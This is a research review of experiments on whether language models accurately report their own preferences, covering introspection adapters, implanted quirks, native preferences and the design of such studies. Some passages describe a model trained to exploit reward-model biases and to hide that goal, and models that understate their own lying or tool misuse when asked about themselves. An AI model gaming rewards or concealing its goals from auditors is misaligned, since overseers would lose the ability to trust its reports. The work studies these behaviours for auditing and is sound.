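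The model's answers changed somewhat anyway, so for some questions the explanations it had trained on no longer matched its behaviour. On those questions, its new explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time and the original model's behaviour the rest of the time, although it had trained only on explanations of the original model's behaviour. The researchers call this introspective coupling because the explanations follow changes in behaviour that nobody taught the model to describe.

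These results came from fine-tuning all the weights. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead, the effect depended on rank:

| Rank of the adapter | Did explanations fit the current model better than the original? |
|---|---|
| 32, 64 or 80 | No, or slightly worse |
| 96 | Yes, by a small margin |
| 128 or 256 | Yes, by an increasing margin |

The model's answers drifted at every rank, so the low-rank adapters' failure wasn't due to a lack of change to describe. However, the researchers set α equal to r, which keeps the LoRA multiplier at 1, so a higher-rank adapter can change the weights more at the same learning rate. With full fine-tuning, a higher learning rate also widened the gap, and there was no gap at the lowest learning rate they tried. Part of the rank effect could therefore come from larger updates.

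The adapter in this sweep taught the model to explain itself, whereas the adapter in the standard experiment contains the preference. The sweep is therefore evidence about how much a model may need to change for its explanations to match its behaviour, but it does not show that high-rank preferences are easier to report.

That helps reconcile it with the rank-1 results of Bozoukov and colleagues. A model needs only one fact about itself to report that it prefers risk, but to report whether a hint would change its answer to a particular chemistry question, it needs information about how it would answer that question. A small adapter may be enough for the first kind of report and not for the second. Native values probably involve both kinds, since a researcher might want to know whether a model is cautious in general and whether caution affected a particular piece of advice.

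### Whether native values are really spread out

So far we have assumed in this comparison that a native value is diffuse. "Diffuse" can describe either the weights or the activations they produce, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Training can change a huge number of weights and still produce a simple change in activations. Suppose training changes a weight matrix by ΔW, and every input to it consists of a part m that is always the same and a part z that varies with the text. The change in the output is

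ΔW(m + z) = ΔWm + ΔWz

The first term is the same for every text. If it is much larger than the second, the change acts like a steering vector, even if ΔW has full rank and alters every number in the matrix.

A low-rank change can also be complicated. The rank-8 adapters of Atkinson and colleagues modify seven matrices in each of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, which allows up to 3,584 directions in total, and later layers can combine their effects nonlinearly. So even if we knew how many weights RLHF had altered, or the rank of the change, we wouldn't know whether caution has a simple representation in the activations.

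Some tendencies learned in ordinary training do seem to depend on only a few directions in the model. Models learn to refuse in ordinary post-training, for example, and researchers could reduce much of that tendency by removing a few directions. In 2024, Andy Arditi and co-authors reported that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reported that removing refusal directions made open models 53% better at detecting injected concepts, without meaningfully increasing false alarms.

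The assistant's general character may be similar. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) write in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that Christina Lu and co-authors found an "assistant axis", the main direction that separates the default helpful persona from other personas. Limiting how far activations move along this axis keeps the model from drifting into role-play or misbehaviour.

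These findings weaken the argument that implanted preferences are unrepresentative because they are simple. But developers train refusal and the assistant persona deliberately, with many examples. A subtler preference, such as favouring privacy over price when recommending software, may have no single direction. Even for refusal, one direction may control the final decision while the judgement about which requests are harmful depends on much more of the network.

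### When a compact preference still doesn't reach the report

A native tendency can be easy to find and still have little effect on what a model says about itself. Guo and colleagues tested this with hints, which already influenced Qwen3-8B before they trained it. They copied activations from one prompt to another at many layers and positions, and measured how much each copy changed the model's answer and its explanation.

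If the answer and the explanation depend on the same activations, copying activations that shift one should also shift the other. The correlation between the two shifts was .20 in the original model. It was .89 after the model was trained to explain itself, or .53 when that training didn't include a penalty for changing its answers. Before training, the model explained itself correctly only 14% to 18% of the time across three tasks, even with examples in the prompt.

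So for this native tendency, the original model made little use of whatever determined its answers when it explained them. The low accuracy may partly reflect the awkward question, which required the model to say both whether its answer would change and what it would become. But the correlation with training suggests that the model had the information and hadn't learned to use it in explanations.

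Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that implanted preferences have the same problem. Fine-tuning may encode a behaviour as a direction, but that direction may not be active when someone asks the model to describe itself. The model may instead give an answer it learned in character training, for example that it is helpful and harmless.

They train a reporting adapter that makes the behaviour's direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. They find the direction by averaging the model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts and subtracting the average on ordinary prompts. The adapter produced at least some correct reports of each of the seven hidden behaviours they tested. When they replaced the direction with a random one, the reports disappeared. On the same models, an introspection adapter like that of Shenoy and colleagues ranged from always correct to never correct,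 depending on the behaviour and how the model had learned it.

Activating a direction might just make a model talk about the concept, as with the injected "bread". The researchers tried to get the model to describe the behaviour rather than act it out, but that doesn't show that the description is grounded. Still, their results show that we can't tell whether a model will report a preference just from where it is stored in the weights, because the preference also has to be active when the model answers.

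### A broad disposition that researchers implanted

Most implanted preferences are single quirks. The one closest to a broad value learned in ordinary training is the *reward-model sycophant*, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during RLHF. It has dozens of habits, all aimed at getting higher scores. The researchers trained it on synthetic documents and examples of the habits, then trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

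Shenoy and colleagues asked this model 100 general questions about itself. Without an introspection adapter, its answers disclosed 2 of 52 habits. With the adapter, they disclosed 16, including a habit that the model was never directly trained on but had picked up by generalising from the others. The answers never mentioned trying to please a reward model.

The increase from 2 to 16 is encouraging because the adapter had trained only on reports of one behaviour per model. But the adapter is prone to false reports, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the 52 habits it would attribute to a model without them.

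The model had learned to conceal the goal, and the adapter had learned to describe behaviours, not the reasons behind them. Either could explain why the goal never came up. The model may also have no single internal state corresponding to the goal, only habits that an outsider can explain by citing it. In that case, a report of the goal would correctly summarise the model's behaviour but would not be grounded as Atkinson and colleagues define the term.

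The same could be true of native caution. A model might add warnings to medical advice, recommend insured investments and avoid guessing at dates, each with a partly different cause. Asking the model how cautious it is would then test whether it can summarise these habits, and a model that answered wrongly might still be able to report each one. To find out, researchers would have to ask about the habits one at a time and compare each answer with what the model does.

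## Testing self-reports on preferences nobody implanted

Researchers can also test self-reports on native preferences directly, by measuring a model's behaviour without implanting anything and comparing it with the model's own description. However, a model can often describe its ordinary behaviour correctly by guessing, which is why researchers turned to implanted preferences in the first place.

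### A hundred characters with no assigned weights

In their third experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tested whether training a model to report implanted preferences also improves its reports of preferences it already had. They created 100 new characters, each making a new kind of purchase with five numerical attributes, but assigned no weights to those attributes. One character was Jean Valjean, from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who chooses between breakfast cereals. Neither Valjean nor cereal had appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the models had to rely on their own idea of what he would want.

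The researchers started with the GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini models that had already learned the preferences of the original 100 characters. Each model made 100 choices for every new character, and the researchers estimated the weights it used with the same kind of regression as before. They also asked for reports in the usual format before and after training the models on correct reports for all of the original characters.

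| Correlation of reported with used weights | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted preferences, held-out characters | .54 | .74 | .50 | .75 |
| Native preferences, new characters | .46 | .71 | .40 | .70 |

Training on implanted preferences improved reports of native preferences at least as much as reports of other implanted ones. The 95% interval for the average improvement on native preferences was .21 to .35, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. For GPT-4o, the variance shared between the weights it reported and the weights it used rose from 21% to 50%. These results are the strongest direct evidence that something learned from implants carries over to native preferences.

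It is also evidence against one explanation of the second experiment, which is that the models had only learned to keep common sense out of their reports. The native weights presumably come largely from common sense, so models that had learned only that should have become worse at reporting them.

These preferences may not be entirely "native", though. The models had already trained on 5,000 choices by characters with random tastes, which might have made them more likely to give Valjean odd tastes too. Plunkett and colleagues describe the weights for the new characters as unchanged by fine-tuning. Having the original GPT-4o make the same choices would test this.

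The weights also describe what the model thinks Valjean would want, not what it values when it acts as an assistant. The new task has the same form as the training task, and Plunkett and colleagues say they have not tested whether the improvement extends beyond choices between options with several attributes.

### How much common sense could explain

The common-sense confound could explain some of this agreement. Anyone who knows that Valjean spent years in poverty might guess that he cares about price, and a model could use that same guess both to pick his cereal and to report his weights.

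In the first experiment, the researchers could rule this out using the models' reports from before preference training. They describe no equivalent control for the third experiment. The original control wouldn't work there because no earlier version of the model has common sense but lacks the native preferences.

One could instead collect common-sense predictions, for example by asking people how much Valjean would care about each attribute. A *partial correlation* then measures how well reported and used weights still agree after removing whatever the common-sense predictions explain in each:

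r(RU·C) = (r(RU) − r(RC) · r(UC)) / √((1 − r(RC)²)(1 − r(UC)²))

Suppose common-sense predictions correlate .6 with both the weights GPT-4o reports and the weights it uses. Controlling for those predictions would reduce the correlation between reported and used weights from .46 to (.46 − .36)/.64 = .16 before training, and from .71 to (.71 − .36)/.64 = .55 after training. Common sense would then explain most of the agreement before training but leave much of the agreement after training unexplained.

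That calculation assumes that training leaves the reports' correlation with common sense at .6, but training may raise it. The table shows how GPT-4o's figures would change if it did. All the correlations with common sense are hypothetical.

| Common sense with choices | Common sense with reports, before → after | Partial correlation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| .60 | .60 → .60 | .16 → .55 |
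| .60 | .60 → .90 | .16 → .49 |
| .75 | .60 → .90 | .02 → .12 |

In the last row, common sense explains nearly everything before and after training. The published correlations of .46 and .71 fit all three rows, so they don't show whether the models learned to report anything about themselves that an outsider couldn't guess.

Training could make reports closer to common sense simply by teaching the models how to use the scale. The prompt asks how "heavily" the model weighted each attribute, and a model might take this to mean importance. It would then give price a high positive number, although the experiment uses negative numbers for attributes that the character wants less of. Here is an invented example for Valjean's cereals:

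| Attribute | Used weight | Guess, read as importance | Same guess with the right signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Flavour | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Price | −80 | 70 | −70 |
| Sugar | −30 | 30 | −30 |
| Packet size | 50 | 40 | 40 |

The first guess has a correlation of −.47 with the used weights and the second almost 1, although the model has no more information about its choices in the last column than in the one before it. The real models can't have made this mistake for every attribute, or they would not have started at .46 and .40. But if they made it for some attributes, the training examples would have corrected it, because about half of the weights in those examples are negative. Researchers could check for this by explaining the signs in the prompt before any training, or by measuring how often the reported signs were wrong.

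A report based on common sense could still be grounded, if a single belief such as "Valjean is poor" produced both the choice and the report. But it would be of little use to an auditor, who wants to learn where a model's choices differ from what people expect. The partial correlation is closer to what the auditor needs because it measures how well reports and choices agree on those differences.

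### What people can report about their own weights

Research on people routinely measures preferences they already have, such as their taste in flats. Morris and co-authors found a correlation of about .80 for preferences of this kind, so the models' .71 and .70 on new characters are a fairer comparison with people than their scores on randomly implanted preferences.

Some of the human evidence is less favourable. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about what would cause it, without observing the actual cause. One of their reasons was that observers who had only heard about the situation tended to give the same explanations.

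With many participants, researchers can separate self-knowledge from such theories by testing whether Anna's report predicts her choices better than the average person's report does. If she cares much less about quiet than most people and says so, a general theory of what people like can't explain her accuracy. An experiment on one language model doesn't allow this comparison. The closest substitute is to compare the model with others, but they were trained on much of the same text and may differ less than people do.

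### Whether another model can do as well

The usual test of privileged access makes such a comparison by training two models on the same data about one of them. The test is awkward for implanted preferences because the second model may acquire them too, but this is less of a problem for native preferences.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported on the same 100 characters in the third experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, so a first check would need no new training. If GPT-4o-mini's reports matched GPT-4o's choices as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, there would be no sign of knowledge specific to GPT-4o.

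*Would this change your answer?* (2026) includes the full test on behaviour that nobody implanted. Its pipeline, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus looks for surprising answers, then edits and reruns the prompts until it finds what causes the behaviour. For example, one model kept misreading the range of a simple function. The error nearly disappeared when the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which suggests that the misleading names had caused it.

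The researchers used these investigations to train models on yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. They got the correct answers by rerunning the model, so nobody had to judge whether an explanation sounded right. They trained the small Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The larger model had carried out the investigations of its own behaviour itself, so it wasn't just learning what a more capable investigator had worked out.

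The training improved predictions on new WildChat conversations and on conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool. Both models also became better at predicting whether their answer to a question would change if a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion on the right answer, were removed, although the training had not targeted hints. The researchers knew of no earlier case in which training a model to explain the causes of its own behaviour had generalised to a different task in this way.

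The researchers also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, with less success. On the hint questions, only the larger model improved noticeably, from .59 to .68. They then gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict the effect of further edits. The explanations helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone.

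To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about Qwen, and trained both again on claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, within the margin of error. All these predictions were about as good as those Claude Opus 4.8 made by reading the same conversations.

So training on native behaviour can generalise to new tasks without giving a model any special knowledge of itself. Qwen may have learned what models like Qwen tend to do, and Llama could learn that from the same examples. The improvement on Valjean's cereals could have the same explanation. If so, a good score on native preferences after training on implanted preferences would show that a general skill had carried over, but not that the skill was introspective.

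The evidence is mixed, however. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues found that a model had an advantage in explaining itself, including on questions with hints. The CHIVE researchers used the same pair of models but found no such advantage with hints, and they say they don't know why the results differ. Binder and colleagues also found no advantage with hints.

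The amount of data may be part of the answer. Li and colleagues found that a model needs fewer examples to learn to explain itself than another model needs to learn to explain it. If that is the main advantage, it could disappear once the other model has seen enough examples. But the amount of data can't be the full answer, because more data didn't close the gap in the main experiment by Binder and colleagues. As far as the published accounts show, nobody has compared the two hint studies at matching amounts of data.

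Some of the advantage may also come from the format of the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that tools for translating a model's activations into words usually work better if they start from a copy of that model. The copy's layers already suit those activations, which may be why it reads them better. That is useful for interpreting models, but it doesn't show that a model can describe its values when asked in plain language.

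The introspective coupling that Guo and colleagues found is a different kind of evidence. It also occurred while other post-training was changing the model's predictions, but only as long as the explanations the model was learning from stayed close enough to its actual behaviour. A second model with only the original explanations would be unable to follow such changes.

A comparison that involves no such training also favours self-explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation of an answer helps another model predict what the first will do on other questions. It compares each explanation with one from a model of a different family that gave the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family tested. The advantage was also significant for the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing and so couldn't have gained from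 access to such reasoning, as other models might have.

This advantage could reflect a model's general views rather than access to how it made a particular decision. Suppose one model rates fees as the most important factor in choosing a pension fund, another rates past returns as most important, and both recommend the same fund. Each will probably cite the factor it rates highest. The first model's explanation will then predict that model's later recommendations better than the second model's explanation does, even if the first model made its explanation up afterwards.

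These findings are compatible if a model starts out with some information about itself that other models could learn from its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the other model was given only a question and an answer. In the CHIVE study, Llama was trained on many examples of Qwen's behaviour, which could have made up for Qwen's initial advantage. If this explanation is right, asking a model is an easy way to learn about its native preferences, but it may not reveal anything that a thorough study of its behaviour would miss.

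### Asking ordinary models what they would do

The experiments above mostly test models trained to report on themselves, or models' explanations of single answers. People who want to know a model's values often just ask it, and the evidence that this works is poor.

Blandfort (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared what models say they would do with what they actually do. He used nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pushback, misusing a tool and lying under pressure. He measured how often each behaviour occurred under different conditions and asked the models to predict their own rates. He also asked them to predict the rates for "capable AI agents in general".

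| What the model answered | Correlation with its behaviour |
|---|---|
| A question about itself | .04 |
| A question about itself, with the test items shown | .24 |
| A question about AI agents in general, with the test items shown | .28 |

The models' direct answers were almost useless for predicting their behaviour. Showing them the test items made their answers more accurate, but the answers were just as accurate when the question wasn't about the models themselves. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Any accuracy seems to have come from a theory of how AI assistants behave, much like the theories that Nisbett and Wilson attributed to people.

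Answers about the model itself understated harmful behaviour compared with answers about a generic agent, the one clear effect of the question's wording. Perez and Long's concern about what human raters reward would explain this. A correlation can hide such a bias, which matters to anyone who wants to know how often the model lies.

The correlation of .04 is also far below the .46 and .40 that Plunkett and colleagues found before training in reporting. Much of that difference may come from the tasks. A model reporting Valjean's weights sees two cereals and a list of the attributes that matter, and it has no trained answer about cereal to repeat. Common sense is probably also a better guide to what Valjean would eat than to how often a particular model gives in under pressure.

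If so, the better results on shopping don't carry over to the values people most want to ask about. Caution and honesty are more like the behaviours in Blandfort's tests, where the question is broad and the model may have learned what to say about itself.

He also tried training models on records of their own behaviour. They learned some narrow predictions, but these gains didn't transfer broadly, and the training changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The same kind of change could be a problem for the experiment with Valjean. As Plunkett and colleagues describe it, they measured the native choices before training the models to report. If that training altered the choices, the later reports were scored against weights that the models no longer used.

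The first finding seems to conflict with the transfer in that experiment and in the CHIVE study. But Plunkett and colleagues tested transfer from one set of shopping choices to another, and the CHIVE researchers trained on many kinds of behaviour from real conversations. Training on a narrow record may not teach a skill general enough to be useful elsewhere.

Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask a model what would have changed its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, 2025) reports that models can't reliably answer this. They usually suggest a change that is much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, they tend to suggest one that is too small to alter the decision.

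This is a demanding test of whether a model knows its attribute weights. In the earlier example, Macbeth has a weight of −100 for quiet and prefers condo A to condo B by 38 points. Condo B would tie with condo A if it became noisy enough for its quiet score to fall from .5 to .12. A model that knew the weights and could apply them could calculate this. But a model might know roughly which attributes matter without knowing where its decision would flip, so Mayne's result is compatible with a correlation of .5 or even .7.

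Lindsey thinks that models are aware of their fine-tuned tendencies at least partly through an introspective mechanism similar to the one he found for injected concepts. One of his reasons is that a model can describe a tendency that comes from a steering vector alone. If the same mechanism worked for tendencies learned in ordinary training, a model should describe itself better than other models describe it. Blandfort found no such advantage, so either the mechanism doesn't work for those tendencies or the models don't use it when someone simply asks.

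### Confessions from models with nothing to confess

Training a reporter on implanted quirks creates another problem when researchers use it on an ordinary model. In the main stage of an introspection adapter's training, the correct answer always names a quirk, so the adapter never has to learn to say that there is nothing unusual.

Later experiments with the adapter that Shenoy and colleagues released for Llama 3.3 70B suggest how false reports arise. When there was nothing to report, the adapter tended to produce confessions from its own training data. So an ordinary model might report an interest in tidal pools because one of the training models had it.

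The experimenters also wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue. For a model with a quirk, the rate of correct confessions collapsed when the beginning was misleading. The ordinary model made a false claim even after a neutral beginning. This also happened without the adapter, so the adapter isn't the only source of false confessions. Once an answer starts to sound like a confession, Llama may simply complete it.

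More surprisingly, they got similar results without any training in self-report. They steered Llama with vectors that other researchers had extracted while it was playing different roles. The "spy" vector roughly matched the adapter's rate of detecting quirks, although the experimenters had expected a spy to conceal them. The "comedian" vector did about as well. The experiments were small and preliminary, and the adapter was still more precise, meaning that a larger share of its claims were correct.

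One explanation is that the model already has information about its implanted preferences, and that almost any push away from its usual way of answering can lead it to report them. Shenoy and colleagues favour a similar explanation, partly because adding a single fixed vector at one layer was enough to improve reports. If the model stores information about its native preferences in the same way, the same kind of push could improve its reports on those too.

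But a model with a quirk may also show it while talking about itself. One model had learned to structure its explanations as a journey that returns to its starting point. With the spy vector, it said that its explanations "circle back to the initial point", but the same answer also described the conversation as a journey. A judge would count this as a correct report, though the quirk may have partly caused it. A cautious model could likewise fill its self-description with warnings, and a judge might take these as evidence of self-knowledge.

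False confessions do more damage when the tendencies are rare. Suppose an auditor has a list of 50 possible tendencies and an ordinary model has five of them. If a reporter names 60% of the tendencies that are present and 10% of those that are absent, it will make three correct claims and four or five false ones. If it names 20% of the absent ones, three of its twelve claims will be correct. The auditor would have to test each claim against the model's behaviour to find the true ones.

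A self-report elicited with an adapter is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test. Running the same adapter on several unrelated ordinary models would show which hypotheses are worth pursuing, since a quirk that appears in all of their self-reports probably comes from the adapter.

The reporters in the experiment with Valjean can invent less, because they can only assign weights to five attributes named in the prompt. They can still make the equivalent mistake by giving a large weight to packet size when it doesn't influence the choice. But the regression would show a weight near zero for packet size, so the false report would lower the model's score.

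## Weighing a result and designing a study that carries over better

A reader who wants to know whether a model accurately describes its own caution may have only an experiment on implanted preferences as evidence. How much the result should change the reader's mind depends on how likely the model was to report the implanted preferences correctly if its reports about its caution are accurate, and how likely if they aren't.

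### How far one result should move a reader

Let p be the reader's belief, before the experiment, that native reports are accurate. Let a be the chance of success on implants if native reports are accurate, and b the chance if they aren't. By Bayes' rule,

P(accurate | success) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

For a failure, a becomes 1 − a and b becomes 1 − b. In the table, p is 30% and all the chances of success are invented.

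| View of implants | a | b | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to report than native preferences | .90 | .60 | 39% | 10% |
| Harder to report than native preferences | .40 | .05 | 77% | 21% |
| Reported by a separate mechanism | .70 | .70 | 30% | 30% |

The first row can be checked with 100 hypothetical models, 30 of which describe their native preferences accurately. Of those 30, 27 succeed on implants, and so do 42 of the other 70. So 27 of the 69 models that succeed on implants, or 39%, also describe their native preferences accurately.

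Two readers could accept the same correlation of .54 from the standard experiment, agree that the experiment has no flaws, and still end up at 39% and 77%. The dispute over whether results carry over is largely about a and b. To settle it, researchers would need to know whether reports get better or worse as implanted preferences become more like native ones.

For a reader who can't choose between the first two rows, the simple average of their answers (58%) is too high, because a success also suggests that implants are easy to report. The chance of success is 69% if they are easy to report and about 16% if they are hard. Someone who began by giving the two views equal odds should therefore be 82% sure after a success that implants are easy to report, and 46% sure that native reports are accurate.

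Requiring a correlation of .8 instead of .3 for success lowers both a and b, and makes a success stronger evidence only if b falls by a larger proportion than a.

### Choosing implants to compare

Researchers should first name the native preference they want to study and the choices that would reveal it, such as whether a model favours privacy over price when it recommends software. They should also specify whether they are studying a general tendency or a particular decision because, as Singh and colleagues note, the standard experiment tests stable traits and not the computation behind a single answer.

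The implants should concern similar choices. Researchers could invent characters with random weights for privacy, price and three other attributes of software, then vary how they implant those weights:

- **Rank:** They can use adapters of different ranks or let training change every weight. The adapters should cover the same layers each time, because the layer affects reports on its own.
- **Position:** They can implant the weights before or after a further round of general training. With the same data in both orders, only the order differs. An early adapter has to be merged into the model's weights first, so that the later training can alter it.
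- **Breadth:** A character's weights can apply only to software, or also to banks, phones and doctors.

In the closest precedent, *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods for each quirk. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models trained in different ways showed the same quirk about equally often, nearly always within 6 percentage points of a reference version.

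Szablewski and colleagues found that outside tools varied greatly in how well they identified the same quirk in models trained in different ways. Which training method made a quirk easiest to identify depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model, so they advise against drawing general conclusions from a single training recipe. They didn't test self-reports, but a self-report study that uses only one kind of implant has the same weakness.

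Matching behaviour is harder when the implants are added at different points in training, because later training may weaken an early one. Researchers can make up for this by training the early implant for longer, but then it differs in amount of training as well as timing. To separate the two, they could add a late implant with the same extra training. If the model's reports about that implant are also unusually accurate or inaccurate, the amount of training is at least partly responsible.

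### Checking what the model does before asking what it values

A model may fluently describe an implanted preference that doesn't control its choices. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained models on synthetic documents about a fictional shipping trade in which AI dispatchers assign crews to voyages. In one set, the dispatchers follow a charter that favours qualified crews who have had less work that year, while in another they choose whatever costs least.

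After ordinary instruction training, the models saw 8,192 example assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the right one under the charter. The researchers then tested them on cases where the charter and cost conflicted. GLM-4.5-Air, trained on the charter documents, followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

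In conversation, the two versions knew the charter equally well and said about equally often that they preferred following rules to maximising profit. A researcher who checked their answers against the documents would have marked both as accurate, even though one had mostly stopped acting on the charter.

A study of a "broad" implant should also measure choices in every domain where the preference is supposed to apply. The charter documents described a single set of principles, but the models followed some parts of it far more reliably than others. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in the example assignments. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents, and Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26%.

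Only implanted preferences that pass this check are worth asking the model about. Wang and colleagues' general validation measures can show whether the training damaged the model in other ways.

### Controls, and a rule fixed in advance

Partial correlations and cross-model comparisons then show how much of a report an outsider could have guessed. The study also needs models with no implanted preferences that go through the same general training and answer the same questions. If such a model gives privacy a weight of −60 for a character with no assigned tastes, the question or the general training produced that answer, and may also have produced the implanted models' answers.

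An accurate report may still not depend on the internal state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes hundreds of models trained to report simple internal signals, such as the activation of one neuron. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct reports taught them to rely on other signals that correlated with the right one. Training on deliberately altered signal values made the reports more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

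A preference study could use the same idea, but scaling down the whole adapter would also weaken any separate description stored in it. The researchers need to change only what produces the choices, which is much easier for one neuron than for a preference about software.

Researchers should also decide beforehand which settings to use and which result would count as transfer, because the settings can determine the answer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer and 37.7% when they made it at a slightly later one. They disclose that they chose the first layer for their main analysis after seeing a wider set of results. Had they reported only one of these figures,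 they could have used it to support a general claim about introspection.

For the software study, one rule might be to conclude that reports transfer if the implanted preferences most like native ones score at least .5 after the common-sense control, and no more than .1 below the least similar implanted preferences.

### An example with twelve kinds of implant

Suppose the researchers use three ranks (rank 1, rank 8 and full fine-tuning), two positions and two breadths, which gives 12 combinations. A rank-1 adapter may be too small for 100 characters, so they might use 20 characters in every model. The table shows two hypothetical sets of faithfulness scores. "Late" means the implant is the last thing the model learned.

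| Implant | Flat: one domain | Flat: many domains | Falling: one domain | Falling: many domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, late | .72 | .69 | .80 | .60 |
| Rank 8, late | .70 | .71 | .75 | .55 |
| Full, late | .71 | .68 | .70 | .50 |
| Rank 1, early | .70 | .71 | .65 | .45 |
| Rank 8, early | .68 | .72 | .60 | .40 |
| Full, early | .70 | .69 | .55 | .35 |

The implant most like a native preference is in the bottom row, learned early by full fine-tuning and applied in many domains.

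In the flat pattern, none of the three differences has much effect on the reports, so a sceptic could no longer dismiss a good score just because the implant was small, recent or narrow. In the falling pattern, the average score drops by .20 from one domain to many, by .15 from late to early, and by .10 from rank 1 to full fine-tuning. Implants would then be harder to report the more they resemble native preferences, as in the first row of the probability table, and success on a late, narrow implant would be only weak evidence about reports of native preferences. If the scores rose towards the bottom row instead, the second row of the probability table would fit better.

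Changing one thing at a time from the standard implant costs less, but it would miss a failure that occurs only when all three changes are combined. Suppose every combination scores .70 except the most native-like one, which scores .10. Early implants would still average .60, so position would seem to matter only a little.

Training the full set of combinations also lets the researchers use every model to estimate the effect of position. With three training runs per combination, that would be 36 models. If runs of the same kind typically differ by .08, the estimate would have a standard error of about .03. The average for any one combination would have a standard error of about .05, because it rests on only three runs.

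None of this shows what happens beyond the tested range. Here "early" might mean 100 million tokens before the end of training, while a native preference may have formed over trillions of tokens, alongside everything else the model learned. The falling scores might level off at .35 or continue to zero. Even the flat pattern might not hold there if fine-tuning of any rank gives a model a stored self-description that ordinary training doesn't.

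Researchers can test the extrapolation on a native preference whose weights they can infer from the model's choices. They would predict the model's score from the trend, publish the prediction and then ask the model for its report. A correct prediction would support the extrapolation for similar preferences, but the extrapolation would remain an assumption for values that affect behaviour too subtly to measure.

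### Implanting values earlier in training

Researchers can make the implants more like native preferences instead of extrapolating. Mid-training, in which developers continue pretraining on selected documents before they teach the model to act as an assistant, partly achieves this. Baines and colleagues mid-trained on up to a billion tokens and updated all the weights, so their implants were neither recent nor confined to an adapter.

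That doesn't guarantee durability, as the 164 examples show. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which also uses synthetic documents to instil values, cites more hopeful evidence from Ji and co-authors, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is much more robust. The two findings may be compatible, because mid-training is tiny compared with pretraining, and the 164 examples taught the model to act against the charter.

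The outcome changed again when Baines and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 4 with reinforcement learning, which most native values have also been subject to, instead of the example assignments. The model trained on charter documents chose crews almost as a control model did when neither model reasoned in writing. When it did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheaper crew.

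Mid-training is expensive, so Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. The mid-trained models also had less coherent preferences than a model without mid-training. A bigger problem for self-report is that the model can repeat statements from its training documents, as with AuditBench. A self-report study would need documents that show choices without stating the rule behind them. Baines and colleagues tried the reverse for two clauses. They kept the descriptions and removed the worked examples, and the models followed those clauses less.

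Character training is closer to how companies shape an assistant's personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version and used it to give three small models 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving or misaligned. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona and had a larger model answer prompts with those statements in its context. They then used DPO to train the small model to prefer these answers to its own.

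The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on both. This second stage makes the model unsuitable for testing self-reports, because it has been trained on its own descriptions of its character. The released models have been through both stages, so anyone who wants to test self-reports would have to rerun the first stage from the published code and data, and check that the larger model's answers don't describe the persona outright.

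The project also offers a way to measure character from behaviour. The researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which. A second model judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 such answers, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, which rank the traits as chess ratings rank players. In one version, they asked the model to pick the trait that "feels most like you", which is already a kind of self-report. Asking for a random choice gives a better standard for checking self-reports, because any consistent leaning comes from the model. Both versions give only an estimate of the persona's strength, whereas researchers choose the weights themselves in the standard experiment.

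Szablewski and colleagues went further and put their quirks into an existing stage of training. They rewrote some of the public data from OLMo 2's DPO stage, then repeated that stage. For the food preference, they edited the original answers to favour Italian dishes. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk in about 11% of attempts on these models, compared with an average of 41% across all the directly trained versions. The researchers expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

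The method requires open training data and the resources to repeat a whole training stage. The models also had only about a billion parameters. They may be too small for a self-report study, since models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reported their preferences backwards in Atkinson and colleagues' study.

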